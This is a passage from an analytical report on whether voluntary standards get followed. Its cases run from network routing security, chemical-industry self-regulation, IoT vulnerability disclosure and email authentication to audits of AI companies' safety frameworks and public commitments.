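This worked for four controls in a simulated internet on the researchers' own computers. Later that year, in the presentation *Assessing the feasibility of routing security compliance tests*, Müller and Bruder (2025) listed trials with real public addresses as the next step. They also recognised that a provider could cheat by applying strict filters only to the two test connections, so they recommended keeping independent measurements of the provider's ordinary traffic alongside the test.

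A better test would let organisers verify members' promises, but they would still have to decide how to handle failures. MANRS now publishes scores that rate network operators as "Ready", "Aspiring" or "Lagging". MANRS's *Community Survey Results* reports that its 38 respondents, most of them from member organisations, slightly preferred letting members who fail either leave voluntarily or stay listed with the bad publicity. They wanted clearer rules and stronger auditing, but not stricter requirements. Such a small group may not represent the whole programme, which had more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, when MANRS (2026) also reported that monthly growth had flattened. The organisers plan to use the MANRS+ controls in a new programme for businesses that buy internet services. Those buyers could refuse to sign a contract with a provider that fails, which would be a stronger incentive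 than a poor score.

Publishing test results would also help researchers. If MANRS applied the same tests to applicants before they joined and to a sample of networks that never applied, it could estimate its own effect much better than outsiders have so far.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Studies of the chemical industry have followed members for longer. American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main trade association required its members to endorse principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In the program's early years, the association relied largely on members' own reports of their progress and had no serious penalty for those that fell behind.

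US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to compare members with other chemical companies over about a decade. They adjusted for each factory's size, the kind of work it did and the toxicity of its releases. They found no evidence that joining sped up members' improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

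Members' emissions still fell, along with those of the rest of the industry. A before-and-after study of members alone would have looked encouraging because it would not have shown that their improvement was unexceptional.

Members may have differed from non-members before they joined. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, found that more polluting companies were more likely to take part in Responsible Care. Such companies have the most to gain from a better reputation. They might also find it harder to improve, so members' slower progress could understate what the programme achieved. But more polluting factories often have more cheap improvements available, which would bias the comparison in the programme's favour.

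Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this self-selection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Their results were worse for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling across the industry, so this mostly means that members' plants cut pollution by less, not that they polluted more each year. The correction depends on finding a factor that affects whether a company joins but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution, and it is hard to be sure that any factor qualifies.

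The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly two thirds, though the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because serious accidents are rare. Members may have followed the parts of the programme that were in their own interest. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Similarly, networks register their own routes more readily than they filter for others' benefit.

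### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to encourage organisations to protect themselves against common cyberattacks with five basic measures, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. To earn the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

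British officials have promoted Cyber Essentials by saying that organisations with the certification make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Insurance claims are useful evidence because they record losses rather than paperwork. But organisations chose whether to seek certification, and those that did may already have had competent IT staff and managers who worried about attacks.

Suppose that 1,000 uncertified organisations make 50 claims in a year and 1,000 certified ones make 4, which is 92% fewer. If the certified organisations would have made 8 claims without the scheme, certification prevented 4 claims and selection accounts for the other 42 of the 46-claim difference. Certification would still have halved claims among those who obtained it, but persuading the remaining organisations to certify might reduce their claims by far less than 92%.

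Claims also depend on who has insurance and who thinks to use it. Small British organisations can receive free cyber insurance when they certify. A firm that never shopped for a policy may forget it has one and so make no claim after an attack. Firms that buy cover separately may do so because they hold valuable data or have been attacked before, which would raise the number of claims in the uncertified group.

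Insurers could reduce these problems by comparing how organisations' claims changed after certification with how claims changed over the same period among similar uncertified customers on the same kind of policy. They could also compare the two levels of certificate. If organisations that passed the technical test made far fewer claims than equally cautious ones that only completed the questionnaire, that would suggest checking the work matters. Even then, firms that volunteer for the harder test are probably more confident of passing it, so the difference could partly reflect which firms chose to take it.

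## Before and after voluntary guidance became a requirement

Governments and large companies sometimes take a practice that a document has recommended for years and make it compulsory. If uptake then jumps, the size of the jump shows roughly how much the recommendation had left undone. Suppose the share of organisations following some advice grows by 4 points a year while it is voluntary, then by 20 points in the two years after it becomes compulsory. If growth would otherwise have continued at the old rate:

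estimated effect of the requirement = 20 − (2 × 4) = 12 points

The earlier increase of 4 points a year is also a generous upper limit on the recommendation's own effect, since some organisations would have adopted the practice without it.

Growth might have sped up that year for other reasons, though. Anticipation is a harder problem, because organisations that expect a rule may comply early, which looks like voluntary uptake. If half of those 4 points a year came from firms preparing for the requirement, advice alone added only 2 points a year, and the requirement had a larger effect than calculated.

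### Security contacts for connected devices

In October 2018 the UK's digital ministry, DCMS, published a voluntary *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, which covers everyday products that connect to the internet (the "internet of things", or IoT). One of its 13 guidelines asks companies to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which gives the public a contact for reporting security flaws, such as a baby monitor that strangers can watch through. This guideline is easy to follow, since it takes only a web page and somebody to read the reports.

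The policy became compulsory on 29 April 2024, when the security rules of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect. Makers of consumer devices sold in the UK must now publish a contact and say when people who report a flaw can expect a response. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

Each year since 2018, the consultancy Copper Horse has looked for such policies on the websites of companies whose connected products sell well at large retailers around the world. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count. The last column of the table covers only makers whose policy also gives timelines, as the UK law requires.

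| Year | Makers checked | With a policy | With a policy and timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 331 | 9.7% | not given |
| 2019 | not given | 13.3% | not given |
| 2020 | 338 | 18.9% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | not given | 21.6% | not given |
| 2022 | 332 | 27.1% | 10.2% |
| 2023, original list | 325 | 31.1% | not given |
| 2023, widened list | 446 | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 458 | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 491 | 40.5% | 27.7% |

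The list has two rows for 2023 because the team added 121 makers that year from a wider range of shops. Panesar, Neve and Rogers (2023) report in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that only six of the added makers had a policy. Among the original makers, the share with a policy kept rising.

Over five years of voluntary guidance, the original list gained 21.4 points, or about 4.3 a year. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, made the first count after the law took effect and found a rise of 11.6 points, the largest in the series. The next year's rise was 4.9 points. With the widened list on both sides of the law, and the old rate of growth as the forecast:

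estimated effect of the law = (40.5 − 24.0) − (2 × 4.3) ≈ 8 points

Changes to the list of makers probably explain little of the jump in 2024. Copper Horse removed 22 entries that year, which would have raised the share with a policy by only about 1 point even if none of the 22 had one. It also added 34 makers, but new entries tend to lower the share (only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 had a policy).

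After the jump, growth returned to almost exactly its pace before the law. Of the 423 makers on the list in both 2024 and 2025, 24 gained a policy and 5 lost theirs, a net gain of 4.5 percentage points. Panesar and colleagues had expected growth to accelerate and were concerned that it didn't.

Extending the trend up to 2022 gave a forecast of just under 40% for 2025. The actual figure was 40.5%, which on its own would suggest that the law had no effect. The 8-point estimate is a fairer measure, because this forecast was for the original makers, while the 2025 figure includes many obscure brands that started far behind. However, the 8-point estimate also relies on a forecast from the original list. Copper Horse publishes its data, so someone could resolve the question by following the original makers through to 2025.

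### Was it the UK law?

Many companies on the list may not sell in Britain, so the worldwide figure could understate the law's effect on the makers it binds. Copper Horse also checks the makers of popular devices at particular shops. The table adds up Copper Horse's figures for the shops it visited in all three years.

| Makers with a policy at | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three UK retailers | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
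| Five EU retailers | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three US retailers | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

UK shops improved fastest in the first year, as one would expect if the law was responsible. US shops improved fastest in the second, although the federal government had only a voluntary labelling scheme for these products. Part of that jump comes from the sampling. The researchers checked 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and best-selling products tend to come from bigger companies. The UK law may also have helped American shoppers, because a policy published for British customers is available to everyone. If so, shops abroad are a poor comparison group, because the law affected their products too.

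The timelines are better evidence, because a general rise in concern about security might lead more makers to publish a contact but wouldn't obviously lead them to say how soon they will reply. In the 2020 data, only 4 of the 64 makers with a policy gave timelines, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2022* (2023). The share of policies with timelines was 39% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025.

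Much of that increase came before the law, which suggests that manufacturers were anticipating it. Inside Global Tech's *IoT Update* (2018) reported that the government already wanted to make parts of the Code legally enforceable when it appeared, so there was never a period when manufacturers had only advice to respond to. Some may also have been following a newer voluntary document, a 2020 European technical standard that built on the Code and also included timelines. The yearly counts can't distinguish the effect of that standard from anticipation of the law.

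Some makers responded to the law. Casio had no security contact in 2023. A year later it had a page named after the Act, but Neve and Rogers found that the reporting form wouldn't open because its permissions were wrong. Casio still passed their test, which checks for a policy and timelines. Citizen's policy covered only the app for its smartwatch, not the watch. Hoover stopped new customers from enrolling in one of its apps on the day the law took effect, citing the law.

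New policies often sit in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher might not look. Others can't be reached. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025. A company with a policy may also fail to act on the reports it receives. The exercise company Peloton handled only 11% of them within the times that its reporting platform recommends. These are individual cases, and nobody has measured how many flaws makers fixed before and after the law. But the cases fit the expectation from Bromley and Powell's work that compliance will improve more than results.

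Policies for handling vulnerability reports were much more common among companies that sell connected equipment to businesses, even though this law covers only consumer products. Of 48 such companies that Copper Horse tracks, 42 had a policy in 2023. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the difference is plausible because business customers can ask about security before they buy, while few consumers ask how a manufacturer handles vulnerability reports.

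### Email authentication in the US government

Email has the same weakness as internet packets, in that senders can forge the address. DMARC is a technical standard that lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) tell receiving mail servers what to do with forgeries. It works in four steps:

1. The owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, adds a cryptographic signature to each message, or does both.
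2. The owner also publishes a DMARC record with one of three instructions for mail that fails the checks: "none" (no instruction), "quarantine" (put it in the junk folder) or "reject".
3. A receiving server checks whether the message passes at least one of the tests for the domain that the reader sees.
4. If it doesn't, the server can follow the instruction, and it can also send the owner a report.

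Voluntary uptake was slow. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found a DMARC record on 4.6% of the million most popular domains in 2017. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) explains that anti-spoofing protocols deliver most of their benefit only once enough domains use them, so the first adopters gain little. An organisation also risks blocking its own mail if it forgets to list one of its servers and then chooses "reject".

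NIST recommended DMARC to federal agencies in September 2016, and the Federal Trade Commission recommended it to businesses in March 2017. On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security made it compulsory for civilian federal agencies. Its order, *BOD 18-01*, gave them 90 days to publish a record with at least the "none" instruction and a year to move to "reject".

Companies that sell email security monitored the results. Agari found DMARC records on 18% of federal domains when the order came out. Three months later the figure was 63%, according to Fortra's *Federal Government DMARC Adoption Surges* (2018). Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reported that after a year it was 85%, and that 74% of domains had a policy instructing receivers to reject forgeries.

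Other counts agree on the starting point but differ on how far agencies got. Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement* (2018), published a week before the final deadline, found DMARC records on 75% of 1,315 domains but a "reject" policy on only 50%, up from 4% a year earlier. Federal News Network (2018) cited a third company's estimate that use of DMARC in any form rose from about 20% to 74%. All three companies sold help with DMARC and used different lists of domains.

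Even the lowest of these estimates is a much larger one-year change than the earlier trend could plausibly have produced. The record is public, so the department could scan for it instead of relying on agencies' reports.

The percentages make the work look more complete than it was. SecurityWeek (2018) reported that 63% of compliant domains weren't used for email. Rejecting everything is easy for those domains, although it still stops criminals from forging their addresses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that 21 of 23 agencies had not done enough to carry out the order by September 2018. Both findings can be true if agencies fixed their simple domains first and left the difficult ones until last. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) puts federal adherence to the order at over 99%, so agencies seem to have fixed most of the difficult domains since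 then.

Federal agencies are unusual because one government can give them all orders. Chile, Mellafe's main subject, has a cybersecurity law for vital services but no comparable order on email. Of the 915 organisations designated under that law, 766 (84%) had errors in their email authentication. These organisations include private companies as well as public bodies, so they aren't a close match for US agencies, but the contrast suggests that a general duty to be secure doesn't achieve what a specific instruction with a deadline does.

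### When a private company makes the rule

*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* suggested in 2017 that large email providers could require authentication themselves. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to do so. Anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must now publish a DMARC record and pass its checks, or Google may reject the mail or send it to spam. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer email services in May 2025.

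A shop that ignores the rule can't reach many of its customers, although no legislature was involved and the shop breaks no law. In the payoff example, publishing a record used to lower a sender's payoff by a few units and bring little in return, but a bulk sender now loses far more by not publishing one.

When Google announced the rules in October 2023, it had some reason to expect them to work. It credited an earlier, weaker requirement for some form of authentication with a 75% fall in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users. That figure counts messages, so a few very large senders could account for much of the fall. The fall also includes mail that Google refused to deliver, whose senders may not have changed their settings.

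The providers' rules allow the "none" instruction, under which the owner doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries. The rules should therefore lead to a large increase in DMARC records and a smaller one in protected domains. A study that counts only records would overstate the benefit.

BCP 38 has no equivalent gatekeeper. A mail server can check the claimed sender's record and reject messages that fail, but a network that receives a forged packet usually can't tell where it came from, so it can't refuse traffic only from networks that fail to filter. The companies that could require filtering are the ones that sell those networks their connections. They would risk losing a customer, while Google risks much less by refusing mail from a careless sender.

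### Frontier safety frameworks become law

AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and more did so after the Seoul summit in 2024. California and the European Union have since turned parts of this practice into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply. Meta declined to sign the code but must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

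| | Seoul commitments (2024) | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Companies that chose to sign | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Set risk thresholds and say what happens if a model reaches them | Describe how the company sets thresholds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and secures its models | The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories to the code do so through a written framework |
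| Who sees it | The public | The public, with redactions allowed | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
| At a new model's release | Don't deploy if the risk would stay above the threshold | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | Signatories give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

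SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and it forbids false or misleading statements about whether they do. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU could begin imposing its fines in August 2026.

These laws make it much harder to study voluntary compliance. Until the end of 2025, a framework on a company's website was at least partial evidence that the company had kept a promise. A large developer that publishes one now may only be obeying California law. Companies faced some legal pressure even before then. When they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, California's legislature was considering a stricter bill, which the governor later vetoed, and the EU had nearly finished the AI Act.

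SB 53 lets a company choose its own thresholds but penalises it for breaking them, so the legally safest framework is one that promises little. Suppose a company made ten specific promises in 2025 and kept six. In 2026 it deletes the four it broke and again keeps the other six. Its compliance rises from 60% to 100%, although nobody has changed how they work. Anyone comparing the two years would have to check what the company promised as well as how many promises it kept.

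Some comparisons remain possible. SB 53 doesn't require frameworks from developers below its revenue or computing thresholds, so their frameworks may still be voluntary if they also fall outside the EU's rules. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay too high goes further than SB 53, which requires companies to describe their risk thresholds but doesn't require them to hold a model back. If companies keep publishing frameworks but drop that promise, it would suggest the law now accounts for much of what they do.

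### Guidance as a draft for later rules

One reading of these cases is that the voluntary phase failed, and that the years of advice mainly delayed a rule that would have worked sooner. Five years after the UK's Code appeared, more than two thirds of the makers on the original list still had no policy. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill* that the government at first preferred self-regulation but turned to legislation partly because of concerns about uptake. In its *Government response to consultation Regulatory proposals for consumer IoT security*, the government pointed out that over 90% of 331 makers reviewed in 2018 lacked an adequate disclosure programme.

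The other reading is that the voluntary guidance supplied the text of the later requirements. The preferred option in the government's *Impact Assessment* was to make the Code's top three guidelines the legal minimum. The US order on email describes its guidance as restating and elaborating on the NIST and Federal Trade Commission documents. The findings at the start of SB 53 contain both readings. They recognise that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and add that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough.

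A draft that people have already tried should contain fewer mistakes. The same US order offers a small example. It also required agencies to disable 3DES, an old encryption method, on their mail servers within 120 days, though NIST had urged users to abandon 3DES only that year. Agencies ran into trouble, and the department had to issue a temporary exception in September 2018. The DMARC part of the order, which drew on more practical experience, needed no exception.

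But regulators don't always make good use of NIST, which wrote the guidance. The GAO's review of the department's orders, *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), found that officials often contacted NIST only a week or two before issuing an order and didn't always incorporate its technical comments.

The two readings are compatible, since a document can fail to change most people's practice and still make a good first draft of a law. They differ more on how long governments should wait before making a recommended practice mandatory. The UK took five and a half years to go from recommending disclosure policies to requiring them. The US government took 13 months to do the same with DMARC, and uptake rose sharply. This comparison makes moving quickly look a little better than it is, because companies had already used DMARC for several years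 and found many of the problems. Still, it suggests that once a practice is well tested and outsiders can check it, further years of recommending it may add little.

The Code can also be used to test how much of the improvement the UK law caused. Three of its 13 guidelines became compulsory, and the other ten stayed voluntary. A laboratory can buy devices and check whether they follow some of the ten, such as encrypting the data a device sends. If devices improved as much on the voluntary guidelines after April 2024 as on the compulsory ones, the law would account for less of the improvement than the yearly counts suggest.

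## Audits of AI companies against their public promises

Outsiders check whether an AI company keeps its promises mostly by comparing them with what the company publishes. When a promise concerns work inside the company, this kind of audit can show only whether the company has publicly described that work.

### Turning a promise into indicators

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety and security of their AI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

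The White House had given no test for deciding whether a company had kept a commitment. In the seventh, on research into AI's risks to society, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned this into four indicators, each a question with a yes-or-no answer:

1. Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
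2. Does it advance AI safety research?
3. Does it take steps to advance privacy?
4. Does it take steps to protect children?

These questions are still too vague to score, so the researchers also had to decide what evidence would count as a yes. A company passed on trust and safety teams only if it publicly named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. On protecting children, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct worked against that goal. Meta passed because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other researchers might have weighed the encryption against the partnerships and failed Meta.

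The researchers derived 30 indicators from the eight commitments and scored the 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. Two of them scored everything separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Companies passed about half of the indicators, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was well above chance, but two well-informed readers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores.

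OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple came last with 4 (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was a little over half. (The paper gives it as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results, while the scores listed for each company average 52.5%. The list would match the results if Adobe had scored 50% instead of the 36.7% shown.)

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score here was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

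The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Half of them made no models that produce audio or images but got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. The automatic points distort the overall totals more, because this commitment had four indicators and a company with nothing to mark could earn as many points from it as Apple earned from all eight commitments.

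### What the White House scores measure

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for weight security when they found no adequate evidence of protection in its own publications, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

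Wang and colleagues defend scoring disclosure by noting that the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. Ignoring leaks and press reports also leaves each company in control of its own score. They accept that too much detail about security could help thieves, but at least one company passed each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could presumably say more without much danger. This is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a company could still raise its score by describing what it already does, without protecting its weights any better.

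The audit also has no baseline. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so nobody can tell from the results what changed after it signed. Their automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did. Some of the actions that earned points may therefore have come before the promise. Every company passed the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to do that without any promise.

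The differences in scores seem to be at least partly a selection effect. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group had two extra months to publish, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that these companies' existing practices were closer to the commitments. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have raised their scores, since the forum publishes guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments, or the companies most interested in safety may have been the ones that joined.

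A researcher could estimate a baseline by using archived websites to apply the 30 indicators to what the same companies had published by June 2023. Scoring a few similar companies that never signed would also help. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish reports that make clear whether they did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Such reports would be useful, although a company isn't a neutral judge of what it would have done without signing.

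### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit in one respect, because they set a deadline. Each signatory was to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarizes the results, saying that six had met every part of the promise, four had met some of it and six had fallen short. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. Even companies that had published everything they promised lost marks because their risk thresholds were vague or left out important risks.

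Four more companies have signed since May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks as of December 2025. The table combines that count with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Record of the 20 signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
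| Published one later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have mattered. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) already counted 12 frameworks in May 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates over half of the frameworks to that year. So there was a burst of publication within a few months of the Paris summit, and then the count stayed flat for the rest of 2025. Most of the companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still recorded no framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) in its *AI Safety Index*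 (2026) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Three of the 12 frameworks can't be an effect of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs before the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, an announcement from the end of the summit, says that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the commitments as drawing on those three frameworks. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. If any non-binding text prompted the earliest ones, METR's proposal is a better candidate than the Seoul commitments.

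The other 17 signatories had no framework before the summit, and nine of them later published one. The Seoul commitments could therefore have caused at most nine frameworks. They probably caused fewer, because companies could also see their rivals publishing frameworks and knew that legislators in California and Europe were considering requirements.

A comparison of five Chinese companies suggests that signing alone may do little to make a company publish a framework. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but none had published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and the Future of Life Institute found no framework from either in mid-2026. Five companies are too few to settle the question, but whatever led most Western signatories to publish apparently didn't affect the three Chinese signatories.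 Chinese companies answer to a government that regulates AI directly, so a public framework may matter less to their reputation at home.

METR also checked whether the 12 published frameworks contained the risk thresholds and the promise to halt that the Seoul text calls for. Nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the whole central promise into their own rules.

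The quality of the text varied too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the 12 frameworks on how well companies identify and manage risk. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. The paper also found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. This vagueness can make a company look better in an audit, because it is hard to show that the company broke an unclear promise.

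### When companies change the promise

Signatories of the Seoul commitments are allowed to change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. A company that learns of a new danger ought to update its tests, but the freedom to revise also lets a company remove a promise before it becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic has revised its framework often. The versions listed in METR's *Published company policies* include 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024) and 3.0 (February 2026), followed by three more by the end of May 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. All four companies are among the six whose frameworks METR had credited with both kinds of halting condition.

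Some of the companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, the pause might make the world less safe. Network operators face a similar problem with filtering. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

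The institute's reviewers accused the companies of changing their own standards after setting them, and concluded that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment. One reason to agree is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. A promise that lapses under those conditions adds little to what the company would have done anyway.

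The companies' position also has some merit. A company that would not have paused alone gives the public more accurate information by admitting it. A conditional promise could also help companies coordinate, because each would lose much less by stopping if it believed the others would stop too. But this would require a way to check that everyone had stopped and a starting point that they all recognised, and the companies' statements so far provide neither.

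Whether the changes broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the text. In the copy archived by AGORA, the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has no exception for what competitors do. But the clause that allows companies to change their approach covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains this promise. A company could argue that it is free to revise even that promise, as long as it explains why. A critic could reply that a commitment companies can revise so freely never bound anyone. An auditor has to choose one of these readings before scoring the company, and that choice will largely determine the score.

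In November 2026, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic announced voluntary delays to its own work. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to, and an audit that counted only promises would miss such restraint. But when a company chooses the length and terms of its own delay, outsiders have no prior standard for judging whether it was long enough. The delays are evidence of some restraint, but weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its position more seriously.

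Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. This fairly describes the pause pledges but is less true of publication, which California now requires of the largest developers. To follow either trend, auditors need to keep dated copies of every framework and record what each revision removes.

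### Asking companies how they did

Auditors can also ask the signatories directly. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They made eight pledges, including to detect such content, educate voters and be transparent with the public about what they were doing (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*).

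A year later, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It looked at three occasions when companies could report their progress. About 85% of the companies gave some information to Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's own website that September. Only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's request in December, after the US election. Companies were apparently more willing to answer a senator than to inform the public, although they had pledged to be transparent with the public.

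The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each pledge as met, partly met or not met, and accepted the companies' own accounts of what they had done. About two thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because a company hadn't submitted a report, and the rest because a report didn't mention the pledge. A "not met" rating therefore shows that a company didn't report on a pledge, and a company that did the work without reporting it would get the same rating as one that did nothing.

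A company's rating could depend on how it worded its reply. The Brennan Center rated Google's pledge to educate the public as partly met based on its website update, which mentioned media literacy only in general terms. It rated the same pledge as met based on Google's letter to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to fact-checking. The Brennan Center used each company's best rating from the three occasions, which is fairer to companies but gives those that wrote more often more chances to do well.

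Companies' replies sometimes have little to do with their promises. The Brennan Center asked Amazon about both the White House commitments and the election accord. Amazon (2025) answered at some length about security, testing and watermarks, but never mentioned elections. In the same collection of emails, Google listed signing another set of promises, the Seoul commitments, among the things it had done to meet the White House commitment on sharing information.

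Communications staff sent the replies from Amazon and the chip designer Arm. The replies may have described the engineers' work accurately, but nobody outside could check, because the accord included no audit and no agreed measure of progress. The Brennan Center noted that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, since the companies might have taken the same precautions without it, or the danger might have been smaller than people feared.

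### Two indices

Two regular indices cover some of the same companies but are not limited to what each company promised. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Its 2023 edition inspired Wang and colleagues' method for the White House audit.

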